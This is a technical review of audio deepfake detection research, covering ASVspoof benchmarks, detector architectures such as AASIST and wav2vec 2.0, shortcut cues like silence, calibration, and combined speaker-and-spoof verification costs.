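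The content of the silence may also differ between real and synthetic speech. Silence in a real recording contains faint room and microphone noise, and Müller and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a synthesiser cannot imitate this noise perfectly, though they did not test this separately.

### Hand-made spectral features

The simplest detectors compute a fixed set of measurements and pass them to a small classifier. The organisers of ASVspoof 2019 supplied one as a baseline for the challenge. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2019: spoofing countermeasures for the detection of synthesized, converted and replayed speech*, describe its measurements, called linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs):

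1. Cut the recording into 20-millisecond frames that overlap by half, and take the Fourier transform of each.
2. Add up the energy in bands spaced evenly from 30 Hz to 8 kHz, and take logarithms.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the shape of the spectrum with 20 numbers. The first few capture its overall level and slope, and the later ones capture finer ripples.
4. Add the rate of change of each number and the rate at which that changes, which makes 60 numbers per frame.

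Evenly spaced frequency bands capture as much detail at high frequencies as at low ones, while mel bands blur the high frequencies, where a vocoder has to fill in the most detail.

The classifier consists of two statistical models, one fitted to genuine frames and one to spoofed frames. Each is a mixture of 512 bell curves. The score of a recording is the average of

log p(frame | genuine) − log p(frame | spoofed)

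over its frames. If one frame is three times as likely under the genuine model and another half as likely, the terms are 1.10 and −0.69, and the average of 0.20 leans slightly towards genuine. Because it averages over frames, this classifier does not use their order.

The baseline's equal error rate (EER) was 8.09%. One of the best single networks in the challenge, a small convolutional network that used the same kind of features, reached 5.06%. A later LFCC system reached 1.92%.

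Hand-made features are still useful in 2026. Liu and Liu combined LFCC statistics with the strength of the spectrum at 23 frequencies where they expected vocoder peaks. Their classifier, a 151-kilobyte set of decision trees, had an EER of 0.021%, the same as a neural detector more than seven times its size. Every generator in that test had also supplied training data, and the EER rose to as much as 6.7% when they left one out of training. They propose the classifier as a first filter that needs little compute and passes suspicious recordings to a larger model.

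### AASIST and graph attention

That neural detector was AASIST, introduced by Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021), in *AASIST*. It reads the waveform directly, so training decides which measurements matter. Some traces, such as a steady tone, appear in one frequency band throughout a recording. Others, such as a click or an abrupt cut, affect many bands at one moment. AASIST represents both kinds and relates them to each other:

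1. A bank of 70 filters turns about four seconds of audio (64,600 samples) into something like a spectrogram with 70 rows. Six blocks of convolutions then compute a grid of features, with frequency on one axis and time on the other.
2. For each frequency band, the network keeps the largest values over time. For each time step, it keeps the largest values over frequency. These two sets of nodes form two graphs, in which every node connects to every other.
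3. Graph attention updates each node with a weighted average of the nodes it connects to. The network computes the weights from the nodes themselves.
4. The network joins the two graphs, so frequency nodes and time nodes also exchange information. It learns separate weights for links between two frequency nodes, between two time nodes, and between one of each.
5. Two copies of this joint stage run side by side, and the network keeps the larger of each pair of outputs. The aim is for each copy to specialise in different artefacts.
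6. Along the way, the network drops the nodes with the lowest scores. An extra "stack" node collects information from the rest, and a last layer turns the result into a score for genuine or spoofed.

Suppose three nodes have the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and attention gives them scores of 2, 0 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weighted average is 0.74, close to the most suspicious node's value of 0.9, while a plain average would be 0.40.

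AASIST, with only 297,000 weights, had an average EER of 1.13% on ASVspoof 2019 over three training runs, and 0.83% in the best run. Without separate weights for different kinds of links, the average was 1.44%. This supports the design only weakly, because the EER of the group's previous detector varied from 1.19% to 2.06% when only the random seed changed.

Five years later, AASIST is still one of the most common designs, but Firc, Staněk and colleagues (2026) found in *SpAArSIST* that part of it has very little effect. Widely used versions of the code divide the stack node's scores by 100 before the softmax. In the example above, the weights would become 0.338, 0.331 and 0.331, so the result would be almost a plain average.

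### Self-supervised speech models

Most current detectors start from a large network already trained on unlabelled speech. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of wav2vec 2.0 with about 300 million weights, trained on speech in 128 languages. The network turns the waveform into a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds. Training hides some of these lists, and the network has to pick the right one for each gap from several candidates, using the surrounding speech. It learns which sounds normally follow one another without needing any fake recordings.

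Tak and colleagues then replaced AASIST's own 70 filters with the pretrained network and continued training both parts on the genuine and spoofed recordings of ASVspoof 2019. With artificial noise added to the training recordings, the error rates on the two 2021 ASVspoof test sets were almost 90% lower than those of ordinary AASIST, and the lowest published at the time. They hypothesise that a network pretrained on varied real speech is less likely to overfit to the quirks of a few attacks.

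Most of the detector's accuracy seems to come from the large network, wav2vec 2.0. When Firc and colleagues replaced AASIST with a plain average of the wav2vec 2.0 outputs, followed by a simple classifier, the EER on the ASVspoof 5 dataset rose only from 4.49% to 4.72%.

### Which 2019 attacks were hardest to detect

The best entry in the 2019 challenge combined seven networks and had an EER of 0.22% over all the attacks in the main test set. AASIST's results for each attack show where a good single detector still made errors:

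| Attack | Type | Waveform generator | AASIST's EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A18 | VC | vocoder for cepstral coefficients | 3.40% |
| A17 | VC | filters an existing waveform | 1.52% |
| A10 | TTS | WaveRNN | 1.06% |
| A12 | TTS | WaveNet | 0.91% |
| A07 | TTS | WORLD, then a neural filter | 0.80% |
| A16 | TTS | joins snippets of real recordings | 0.72% |
| A15 | TTS, then VC | WaveNet | 0.65% |
| A19 | VC | filters the spectrum | 0.62% |
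| A08 | TTS | neural source-filter model | 0.44% |
| A11 | TTS | Griffin-Lim | 0.31% |
| A14 | TTS, then VC | STRAIGHT | 0.14% |
| A13 | TTS, then VC | filters an existing waveform | 0.10% |
| A09 | TTS | Vocaine | 0.00% |

The WaveNet attacks, A12 and A15, were the fourth and seventh hardest to detect of the 13 attacks. The two hardest, A17 and A18, do not use a neural vocoder. They alter a recording of a real person, so much of the original signal survives. They were also among the least successful against the speaker verifier, which limits the harm they could do.

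*ASVspoof 2019: Future Horizons in Spoofed and Fake Audio Detection* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports similar results for the challenge entries. A17 was the hardest attack to detect, and A10, A13 and A18 were also challenging. A08, A12 and A15 were easier than A10, although all four use neural waveform models. Todisco, Wang and colleagues suggest that A10 was harder because its developers trained the system end to end, or because its speaker encoder came from speaker verification. However, A11 has the same front end, and AASIST's EER for A11 is less than a third of that for A10, so the change from Griffin-Lim in A11 to WaveRNN in A10 must also matter. Difficulty also depends on the detector, since many teams struggled to detect A13 in 2019 but AASIST has little trouble with it.

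### The silence shortcut

Müller and colleagues showed that detectors could do well on this dataset for a reason unrelated to synthesis quality. They trained a small network on only the length of the silence at the start of each recording, and it had an EER of 15.1% on the main test set, where guessing would give 50%.

They then removed the silence at both ends and retested several full detectors:

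- **RawNet2**, an official ASVspoof baseline that reads raw waveforms, had an EER of 3.6% with the silences left in. After training on trimmed recordings, its EER was 15.5%.
- **A recurrent network** trained with the silences had an EER of 7.4% on the original test recordings and 35.3% on trimmed ones.
- **A convolutional network** with an EER of 5.9% on full recordings rose to 24.7% when it worked from random 2.4-second slices, which often miss the silence.

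These experiments show that the length of the silence is informative and that detectors get much worse without the silence. The detectors weren't necessarily measuring its length, because trimming also removes the background noise in it, which may be a legitimate sign of a real recording. When the researchers supplied the length as an extra input, the results did not improve, presumably, in their view, because the networks could already infer it.

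The silence shortcut may also partly explain how the attacks rank in difficulty. Müller and colleagues found that silence revealed the fakes mainly in attacks A07 to A16. The other three, A17 to A19, convert recordings of human speech and can keep their pauses, and A19 leaves the non-speech frames unchanged. A17 and A18 were the hardest attacks for AASIST, while A19 uses a method that also appears in the training data.

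*Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) had already found that many models exploited silence as a trivial cue in the replay recordings of the same challenge. The problem persists in newer detectors because researchers still train on this dataset. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of the pre-trained WavLM network. When they trimmed the silence from only the test recordings, the EER rose by between 6.3 and 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. Trimming hurt detection most for A10, the WaveRNN attack, by 16.7 to 24.3 points, and slightly helped it for A17. A10 is therefore harder to detect than its ranking on untrimmed recordings suggests.

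Elabid and Arar also cite Xiao and colleagues' analysis of two other pre-trained networks. In that analysis, silence explained 13% to 14% of the difference between genuine and fake speech on the 2019 test set, but less than 1% on recordings of public figures from the internet. A detector that relies on silence would gain little from it on such recordings.

### Copy synthesis

One remedy is to build fakes with the same silences as the real recordings. In copy synthesis, a researcher computes the mel spectrogram of a genuine recording and uses a vocoder to turn it back into sound. The copy has the same speaker, words, timing and pauses as the original. Apart from what the spectrogram loses, the two recordings differ only in the trace the vocoder leaves, so a detector trained on such pairs has to learn that trace. The method also takes little work because it needs no transcripts or text-to-speech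 system.

Wang and Yamagishi copied the 2,580 genuine training recordings of ASVspoof 2019 with four fast vocoders, including HiFi-GAN and WaveGlow, to make 10,320 fakes. Their detector, a wav2vec 2.0 network with a small classifier on top, worked best when they first fine-tuned the vocoders on the same genuine recordings. Converting the audio to another sampling rate and back probably made the training data worse, because the detector can learn the traces of the conversion.

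They also used the pairing directly. For each recording, an extra loss rewards the network when its features resemble those of recordings of the same kind, genuine or fake, and differ from those of the other kind. With one recording of each kind for comparison, the loss is

−log( e^(a/0.07) / (e^(a/0.07) + e^(b/0.07)) )

where *a* is the similarity to the recording of the same kind and *b* the similarity to the other. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8, the loss is 0.21. If training lowers *b* to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.003. Since the copy lines up with its original frame by frame, the network can compare the same instant of the same word in both.

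The table compares this detector with an identical one trained on the attacks in the 2019 dataset. Both used the extra loss and the same artificial noise, but only the copies allow exact pairing.

| Test set | EER after training on the 2019 attacks | EER after training on vocoder copies |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.21% | 2.21% |
| ASVspoof 2019, non-speech trimmed | 9.00% | 3.79% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed and transmitted | 3.30% | 17.90% |
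| The same, non-speech removed | 26.98% | 14.57% |
| WaveFake, a collection of vocoder copies | 24.62% | 2.50% |
| In-the-Wild, recordings of public figures | 17.07% | 7.55% |

Training on copies gave worse results on the two ordinary ASVspoof sets and better ones on the other four. Trimming the 2019 recordings multiplied the EER of the conventionally trained detector by more than 40 but less than doubled that of the detector trained on copies. This would be expected if the conventionally trained detector had learned from the 2019 attacks to rely on silence. The 17.90% is a real weakness, and Wang and Yamagishi suggest that adding compressed speech to the training data might reduce it.

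Training on copies alone doesn't work for every detector, however. Ordinary AASIST, trained on four such sets of copies, had EERs between 35% and 61% on the 2019 test, compared with 1.5% after normal training. An LFCC detector also did badly, with EERs between 24% and 41%. Only the detector with a pre-trained speech network generalized from the copies to complete fakes.

Even that detector did worse on attacks that used autoregressive vocoders, such as WaveNet and WaveRNN. The researchers had left these out of the training data because generating the copies would have taken too long. Conventional vocoders were also missing from the training data but caused less trouble. A plausible reason for the difference is that WaveNet generates sound in a way that leaves fewer of the upsampling traces that the four fast vocoders share.

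*Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) argues that most trained detectors respond to the vocoder's trace rather than to errors in the spectrogram the vocoder receives. If so, they could wrongly reject real speech that has passed through a neural codec and miss fake speech that has no neural vocoder trace.

### Identifying the vocoder

If vocoders leave different traces, a classifier should be able to identify which one produced a clip. Yan, Yi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio* with eight vocoders, including WaveNet, HiFi-GAN, Parallel WaveGAN and Griffin-Lim. All eight received spectrograms from the same first network, and the test speakers were not in the training data. The best classifier, an image-style network using LFCCs, had an F1 score of 99.99%, where 100%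 would mean no errors. WaveNet was as easy to recognise as the rest. With other features and classifiers, Multiband-MelGAN, a fast adversarial vocoder, was usually the hardest to recognise.

The task was easier because the training clips came from the same eight vocoders. A year later, *Distinguishing Neural Speech Synthesis Models Through Fingerprints in Speech Waveforms* (2023) used copy synthesis to separate the effects of a vocoder's design from those of its training. The design left a strong fingerprint, and different training of the same design left a weaker one.

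Identifying the vocoder doesn't reveal which system made a fake, because developers can attach the same vocoder to many different text-to-speech networks. *Traceable TTS* (2025) describes earlier findings that the vocoder's fingerprint dominates and may hide that of the network before it, and that tracing works poorly for systems absent from the training data. It proposes a separate classifier that tests whether a clip came from one particular text-to-speech model.

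### What current detectors respond to

Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, examined three detectors trained on ASVspoof 5. All three build on WavLM and have similar EERs: 4.06% with AASIST on top, 5.26% with a design called CA-MHFA and 3.98% with one called SLS. The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that divides a score among the parts of the input. It starts from average genuine speech and moves gradually towards the recording. Each number *h* in the network's input, with the value *h′* at the start, contributes

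(*h* − *h′*) × the average slope of the score along the way

If a number goes from 1 to 3 and the average slope is 0.5, the change adds 1 to the score. Adding up the contributions at each instant shows when in the recording the evidence for a fake occurs.

Three annotators listened to the moments that most influenced the detectors' scores in 100 recordings. AASIST's score depended mostly on silence and background noise, and unusually clean silence counted as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA relied on short stretches inside words, especially "s" sounds. SLS responded to word endings and to missing or unnatural frequency bands.

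To check this, the researchers replaced most of the information in non-speech frames with that of average genuine silence. At its old threshold, AASIST then accepted 99.99% of the fakes, up from 4.06%. SLS accepted 47% and CA-MHFA 5.5%. The figure for AASIST exaggerates its dependence on silence. Nearly all its scores had moved towards genuine, but it could still tell most fakes from real speech with a new threshold, and its EER rose only to 5.08%.

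A second test supports the researchers' account less well. They smoothed over the loudest speech sounds, which should have hurt CA-MHFA most. Its EER barely changed, at 5.17%, while AASIST's jumped to 17.81%. Staněk and colleagues think AASIST reacted to the edit itself. The loudest sounds are also mostly vowels, so the test may have missed the consonants that CA-MHFA relies on.

Chhibber and colleagues found similar differences between speech sounds with a detector that gives each sound its own weight in the final score. Stops such as "t", fricatives such as "s", and nasals such as "m" were the most informative, and vowels were less so. They also trained a separate detector on each group of sounds from the 2019 dataset, and the groups ranked in the same order.

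Breathing was one of the few cues that affected Staněk and colleagues' three detectors in the same way. Natural breaths moved their scores towards genuine, and distorted breaths moved them towards fake. This cue is unreliable against a synthesiser that produces convincing breaths, as the original WaveNet did in 2016.

Most of the high-confidence errors by all three detectors also involved heavy compression. They often classified genuine recordings as fake after compression with phone or internet codecs. The speech in these files was flat, and the detectors treated the damage as a sign of synthesis.

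## Detecting unfamiliar attacks, alone and with speaker verification

A spoof detector learns how the fakes in its training data differ from the genuine recordings, but the audio it is later used on may resemble neither. For example, the third upsampling layer of HiFi-GAN V1 receives about 5,500 values per second of speech and can leave a tone at 5,500 Hz, while CosyVoice2 leaves one near 6,000 Hz. A detector that has learned to detect only the first tone may miss the second.

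A traditional phone line carries nothing above 4,000 Hz, so it removes both tones. Compression formats such as MP3 discard detail that listeners are unlikely to notice, which can include weak vocoder traces. Compression also distorts genuine speech, which detectors may then mistake for fake speech.

### ASVspoof 2021

*ASVspoof 2021* (2022), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, describes a challenge that tested both problems. For the telephone task, the organisers sent genuine recordings and the 13 attacks from the 2019 test set through real internet phone systems and, in one condition, from a mobile phone over the public network. The 54 teams could train only on the clean 2019 recordings, although they could compress these themselves.

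Detectors worked fairly well on audio sent over phone calls. The best entry had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.32%, against 9.26% for the best baseline. Detection was better over connections that kept 16,000 samples a second than over those with 8,000, and worst over the public telephone network and the low-bitrate GSM codec. Detection worsened most for the voice converter A18, which was already hard to detect in clean audio. For the ten best entries, the median combined cost of detector and verifier errors on A18 rose from 0.4 to over 0.8 when the call went over the public network. Distance made little difference, since calls from France to Singapore gave much the same results as calls within one building.

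Results on the deepfake task were much worse. The task used audio compressed with MP3 and similar formats. It added recordings from two voice conversion contests to the 2019 material, and included more than 100 attack systems. On a preliminary test set without the added recordings, 23 of 33 entries had EERs below 10%, and the best was below 1%. On the final set, every entry had an EER above 15%.

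The obvious explanation is that the detectors did not recognise the new fakes. Liu and colleagues checked this by mixing the sources of genuine and fake speech, and the results for the best entry point elsewhere:

| Genuine speech from | Fakes from | EER |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 dataset | all sources | 0.55% |
| 2020 contest | all sources | 16.98% |
| 2018 contest | all sources | 23.39% |
| all sources | all sources | 15.63% |

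The detector separated the new fakes from familiar genuine speech almost perfectly. It failed because it gave low scores to unfamiliar genuine speech and confused it with the fakes.

Silence probably explains part of this. Liu and colleagues scored each uncompressed recording only by the share of it that was not speech. This score had an EER of 10.36% when the genuine speech came from the 2019 dataset and 37.59% when it came from all the sources. In the recordings from the two contests, speech from neural vocoders was harder to detect than speech from conventional vocoders or joined snippets, whatever the compression format.

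A third task covered replayed recordings and seems to have been the hardest, probably because the teams had to train on simulated rooms but the test used nine real ones.

Detectors improved quickly on the other two tasks after the challenge. A single detector that started from a large pre-trained speech network reached an EER of 0.82% on the telephone task and 2.85% on the deepfake task.

### ASVspoof 5 with and without outside data

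The next edition, ASVspoof 5, changed the genuine speech, the attacks and the compression, and none of the 16 attacks in its main test appears in the training data. The organisers also trimmed the silence from both ends of the test recordings, removing the shortcut that had helped detectors in 2019.

In Track 1, which tests spoof detectors alone, teams could enter under closed rules, with only the supplied training data, or open rules, which also allowed outside data and pre-trained networks. These are some of the results from Wang and colleagues, who identify teams by number:

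| System | Rules | EER | Lowest possible cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 baseline | closed | 36.04% | 0.827 | 0.992 |
| AASIST baseline | closed | 29.12% | 0.711 | 0.930 |
| T32 | closed | 8.61% | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| T24 | closed | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| T45 | open | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T27 | open | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 |

AASIST's EER on the 2019 test was about 1%, so this test is far harder. The best closed entry cut the baseline's error by more than two thirds, and the best open entry's error was two thirds lower still. Nearly all the leading teams in both groups combined several detectors, and one team combined ten. The leading open entries started from wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, which were pretrained on large amounts of varied speech, while the closed entries could train on genuine speech from only 400 people.

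Commercial detectors have since achieved lower error rates. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) lists EERs of 0.38% to 0.79% for four of them on ASVspoof 5 recordings, using figures from the public leaderboard Speech DF Arena. Neural Defend's own detector caught 15 of the 16 attacks at least 99.9% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with 2.59%, because the leaderboard doesn't document which part of the test set it uses and the challenge teams had to respect limits on their training data.

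### Difficult attacks and neural codecs

Under the closed rules, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, and the easiest were two modern voice-cloning systems. MaryTTS may have been hardest because none of the eight training attacks joins recordings. Under the open rules, MaryTTS was among the easiest, and the hardest was YourTTS, a pre-trained neural voice-cloning system.

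Wang and colleagues also compared types of compression in their 2026 analysis of the challenge. Meta's neural codec EnCodec was the most difficult, followed by conventional codecs at 8,000 samples a second and then those at 16,000. On EnCodec recordings, the best closed entry had a cost of 0.35 and the second best 0.55, while the top three open entries all had costs below 0.2.

EnCodec makes detection difficult because its decoder works much like a vocoder, so a genuine recording that has passed through it can carry traces like those of a fake. The challenge still counts such a recording as genuine because it defines a spoof as the output of text-to-speech or voice conversion. Some participants questioned this definition. Neural noise removal could leave similar traces in genuine speech.

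### Uncalibrated scores

The last two columns of the table above show a separate problem. The organisers charge each detector a cost for its errors:

cost = 1.90 × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The 1.90 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine recording: (0.95 × 1) / (0.05 × 10) = 1.90. A detector that rejects 2% of genuine recordings and accepts 4% of fakes has a cost of (1.90 × 0.02) + 0.04 = 0.078, compared with 1 for a detector that accepts everything.

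The lowest possible cost uses the threshold that works best on the test set, which the organisers can find only because they know the right answers. A real service has to choose its threshold in advance, so the actual cost uses a fixed threshold of −log 1.90 = −0.64. This is the right choice if each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the recording's likelihood if genuine divided by its likelihood if fake. The detector then rejects a recording only when it is at least 1.9 times as likely if fake as if genuine.

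T45, the most accurate detector in the challenge, produced scores from 0 to 1, like probabilities, instead of log-likelihood ratios. Every score was therefore above the threshold of −0.64, so T45 accepted every fake and had an actual cost of exactly 1. Fourteen of the 34 results listed under the open rules had the same actual cost. Teams had little reason to calibrate their scores, because the organisers encouraged calibration but did not require it or use calibrated scores for the ranking.

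Wang and colleagues greatly reduced T45's cost by converting its scores *y* with the formula log(*y* / (1 − *y*)), which turns 0.9 into 2.20 and 0.2 into −1.39. The conversion keeps the scores in the same order, so the EER doesn't change. T27 had already calibrated its scores by fitting a conversion to labelled examples, and its actual cost was close to the lowest possible.

Calibration fitted to one kind of audio may not work for another. In 2021, genuine speech from the two contests scored lower than familiar genuine speech, so a threshold chosen on the familiar recordings would have rejected too many of the contest recordings. The AASIST detector that Staněk and colleagues tested had a similar problem after they altered the silences.

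### Recordings from social media

Wang and colleagues asked the five best open teams to run their unchanged challenge systems on other datasets, and four agreed. Each test had 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. One test used recordings from In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech of 58 celebrities and politicians, taken from social networks and video platforms.

The four systems had EERs between 3.3% and 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 and between 6.9% and 14.7% on In-the-Wild. On the older ASVspoof sets, their EERs were 10% to 27%, even though many of those attacks predate the ones they were trained on. No team did substantially better than the others overall.

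More varied training data helped only somewhat. Wang and colleagues trained another wav2vec 2.0 detector on seven combinations of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets and tested each on 14 datasets. The best combination, ASVspoof 5 with the 2015 set, still had an EER of 12.65% on the pooled test recordings.

A flaw in the ASVspoof 5 training data may explain part of the failure. In *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026), Dao, Matrouf and colleagues sorted the training recordings into 32 groups by what the speakers say. The genuine recordings fell mostly into a few groups, and most groups contained only fakes. A detector could therefore learn to recognise what speakers say, which would not help it on other recordings.

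Dao and colleagues trained a detector to ignore the words being spoken. They first taught a separate network to recognise 10,300 phrases, read by many different people. They then gave the detector two outputs, one to separate genuine from fake speech and one to imitate this network. Corrections from both outputs would normally improve the shared layers at both tasks. They reversed the sign of the corrections from the second output, so the shared layers became worse at representing the words. Because this could also remove useful information, they limited how much information could pass through the second output, to remove mainly the strongest cues about the words.

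The table gives the EERs of the challenge systems and of this detector, with and without the removal of the words:

| Test set | Four challenge systems | Dao and colleagues, words kept | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30–4.33% | not reported | 5.26% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.27–26.63% | 9.48% | 4.07% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.13–25.57% | 11.55% | 5.58% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.63–14.87% | 4.83% | 3.09% |
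| In-the-Wild | 6.85–14.71% | 4.30% | 1.88% |

The detector was slightly worse than the challenge systems on ASVspoof 5 and much better on the four other sets. The middle column is the fairer comparison because it uses the same detector and training set and differs only in how the words are treated. Removing the words more than halved the EER on three of the four other sets.

Errors remain large for some kinds of fake. On CodecFake, a collection of fakes made with neural codecs, the EER fell from 30.33% to 20.28%. Good results on In-the-Wild also do not show how well a detector would work on phone fraud, since the dataset's recordings come from public media and mostly feature well-known voices.

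### Differences between speaker groups

A detector with a low average EER can still do worse on some groups of speakers. Earlier studies reached conflicting results on gender. One found that detectors trained on women's voices did better than those trained on men's, and another found that detectors wrongly flagged men more often. In *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues argue that the results conflicted because none of the studies had controlled the proportion of men and women in the training data.

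One study trained 384 small detectors on ASVspoof 5, each for a single attack, with training sets that ranged from all women to all men. For 31 of the 32 attacks, the gender with less training data had the higher error rate, whichever gender that was. Detectors that used features from WavLM had gender gaps 3.0 to 4.3 times larger than those that used plain spectrograms. Balancing the training data nearly closed the gap for the spectrogram detectors but left most of it for the WavLM detectors, perhaps because WavLM had already learned differences between men's and women's voices from its own training data.

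Voice conversion produced the largest gaps, which Fursule and colleagues attribute to the source speaker's gender persisting after conversion. The gaps may differ in size in practice, because every attack, and possibly some speakers, appeared in both training and testing.

Separate thresholds for men and women do not close the gap in EER between them. Fursule and colleagues tried six ways of adjusting the threshold, including one that used the test set's correct labels, and the gap stayed at 1.317 percentage points. Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other but doesn't reduce the overlap between scores for genuine and spoofed speech. Separate thresholds can still equalise one kind of error between men and women, such as wrongly rejected genuine speech, but this worsens the other.

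All the ASVspoof challenges so far have used only English, and Wang and colleagues note that detectors trained on English may do worse on fakes in other languages. One remedy they describe is to add synthetic English speech with foreign accents to the training data.

### Combining speaker and spoof scores

A bank has to check whether the voice is the customer's and whether the speech is genuine. The simplest way is to run a speaker verifier and a spoof detector, and accept the caller only if both scores are above their thresholds. Each system adds its own false rejections, so if the verifier rejects 3% of real customers and the detector 4%, the bank turns away up to 7%.

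Other systems combine the two scores into one. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues explain why simply adding them works badly. Let *a* be the log-likelihood ratio for the customer against another person, and *b* the ratio for the customer against a fake. Suppose an excellent clone has *a* = 6 and *b* = −3, while a real customer on a poor line has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.5. Both sums are 3, so no threshold on the sum can reject the clone and accept the customer.

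Decision theory gives a better rule:

s = −log((1 − ρ)e^(−a) + ρe^(−b))

Here ρ is the share of fakes among the attempts that the system should reject. With ρ = 0.5, the clone scores −2.3 and the customer 1.5. A high value of *a* or *b* can't make up for a very low value of the other. One leading ASVspoof 5 team took the smaller of the two scores, an even simpler rule with much the same effect.

The rule works only if both scores are calibrated, because otherwise the one with the larger numerical range dominates. In the system that Kurnaz and colleagues built, the detector's raw output, read as log-likelihood ratios, scored 7.08 on a measure where a coin toss scores 1 and lower is better. Calibration reduced this to 0.37.

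An integrated model gives a single answer without separate systems and can learn directly from the combined task. But if it outputs only one number, the operator can't tell whether it rejected a caller because of the voice or because of signs of synthesis. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026), by Tan, Zhang and colleagues, describes a network that avoids this problem. It takes an enrolment recording and a new recording together and produces three scores, for the customer, another person and a fake. A formula like the one above then turns these scores into a decision.

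### The a-DCF cost

Comparing such different designs requires a measure that uses only the final decisions. An earlier ASVspoof measure assumed a separate verifier and detector, so Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) introduced the architecture-agnostic detection cost function in *a-DCF*. With the weights that ASVspoof 5 uses, it is

a-DCF = 1.58 × (customers rejected) + 0.16 × (impostors accepted) + 0.84 × (fakes accepted)

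The weights assume that 94.05% of attempts come from real customers, 0.95% from impostors using their own voices and 5% from fakes, and that accepting an impostor or a fake is penalized ten times as heavily as rejecting a customer. A system that accepts everybody would therefore have a total penalty of 10 × 0.0095 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.595. Dividing by this total gives weights of 0.9405 / 0.595 = 1.58 for customers, 0.16 for impostors and 0.84 for fakes, so a system that accepts everybody scores 1.

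Here are two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers rejected | 2% | 8% |
| Impostors accepted | 1% | 5% |
| Fakes accepted | 30% | 5% |
| Cost of rejected customers | 0.032 | 0.126 |
| Cost of accepted impostors | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Cost of accepted fakes | 0.252 | 0.042 |
| **a-DCF** | **0.285** | **0.176** |

System B is better by this measure, although it rejects four times as many customers and accepts five times as many ordinary impostors. But if fakes fell from 5% of attempts to 0.5%, with customers making up the difference, the weights would become 6.80, 0.66 and 0.34. System A would then have a cost of 0.25 and System B 0.59. An operator would therefore choose System B only if it faced regular attacks.

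### Joint results in ASVspoof 5

Track 2 of ASVspoof 5 scored combined systems in this way on audio with telephone codecs. The table gives the lowest possible a-DCF of each:

| System | Rules | a-DCF |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier without a spoof detector | closed | 0.6869 |
| The same verifier with AASIST | closed | 0.6806 |
| Integrated baseline | closed | 0.5741 |
| Best entry | closed | 0.2814 |
| Second-best entry | open | 0.1156 |
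| Best entry | open | 0.0756 |

Adding AASIST to the verifier hardly helped, which is unsurprising because AASIST misclassified 29% of the Track 1 recordings at its EER threshold. The integrated baseline did better, but all the top entries combined separate verifiers and detectors, so this does not show that integrated models are superior. The best open entry used one verifier and 12 detectors, which suggests that its designers found detecting spoofing harder than verifying speakers.

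At a cost of 0.0756, the best system rejects at most 4.8% of customers and accepts at most 9% of fakes. It could reach either limit only if it made no errors of the other kind. Both limits apply only at the best threshold for this test set, so an operator who had to set the threshold in advance might do worse.

*SASV 2022* (2022) reports that in an earlier contest, which used the clean 2019 recordings, the best of 23 teams had an EER of 0.13% on the combined task, lower than a leading verifier's EER against ordinary impostors alone. The organisers hoped the results would ease concerns about spoofing, but the much higher error rates of the ASVspoof 5 baselines show how far such results depended on the data.

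### Later joint systems

Later work has mostly tried to get similar accuracy from simpler systems. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses a single pre-trained speech network for both tasks and reaches an a-DCF of 0.092, which would have placed second under the open rules. The researchers compressed some of their training recordings with the seven codecs used in the test, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar codec.

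Kurnaz and colleagues kept the verifier and detector separate but trained them together, which lowered the a-DCF from 0.251 to 0.196. The EER for fakes fell from 11.9% to 7.6%, while the EER for ordinary impostors rose from 4.2% to 8.0%. This trade-off matches their weighting, which counted fakes twice as heavily as impostors, but a bank that faces mostly ordinary impostors would be worse off. Because their weights differ from those of the challenge, 0.196 can't be compared with 0.0756.

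On ASVspoof 5, the three-score model of Tan and colleagues had an a-DCF of about 0.60, no better than earlier integrated models. Starting from a large wav2vec 2.0 network lowered this to 0.45. The adversarial attacks and MaryTTS caused most of the remaining confusion. On SpoofCeleb, a dataset made from internet recordings of celebrities, the model's a-DCF was 0.13, compared with 0.24 for the best earlier model.

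Keeping three scores also lets an operator change the assumed share of fakes without retraining. When Tan and colleagues reduced the share of fakes from 5% to 0.5%, this adjustment lowered the a-DCF on ASVspoof 5 from 0.92 to 0.86. The improvement is small, and a system scoring 0.86 is only slightly better than one that accepts everybody.

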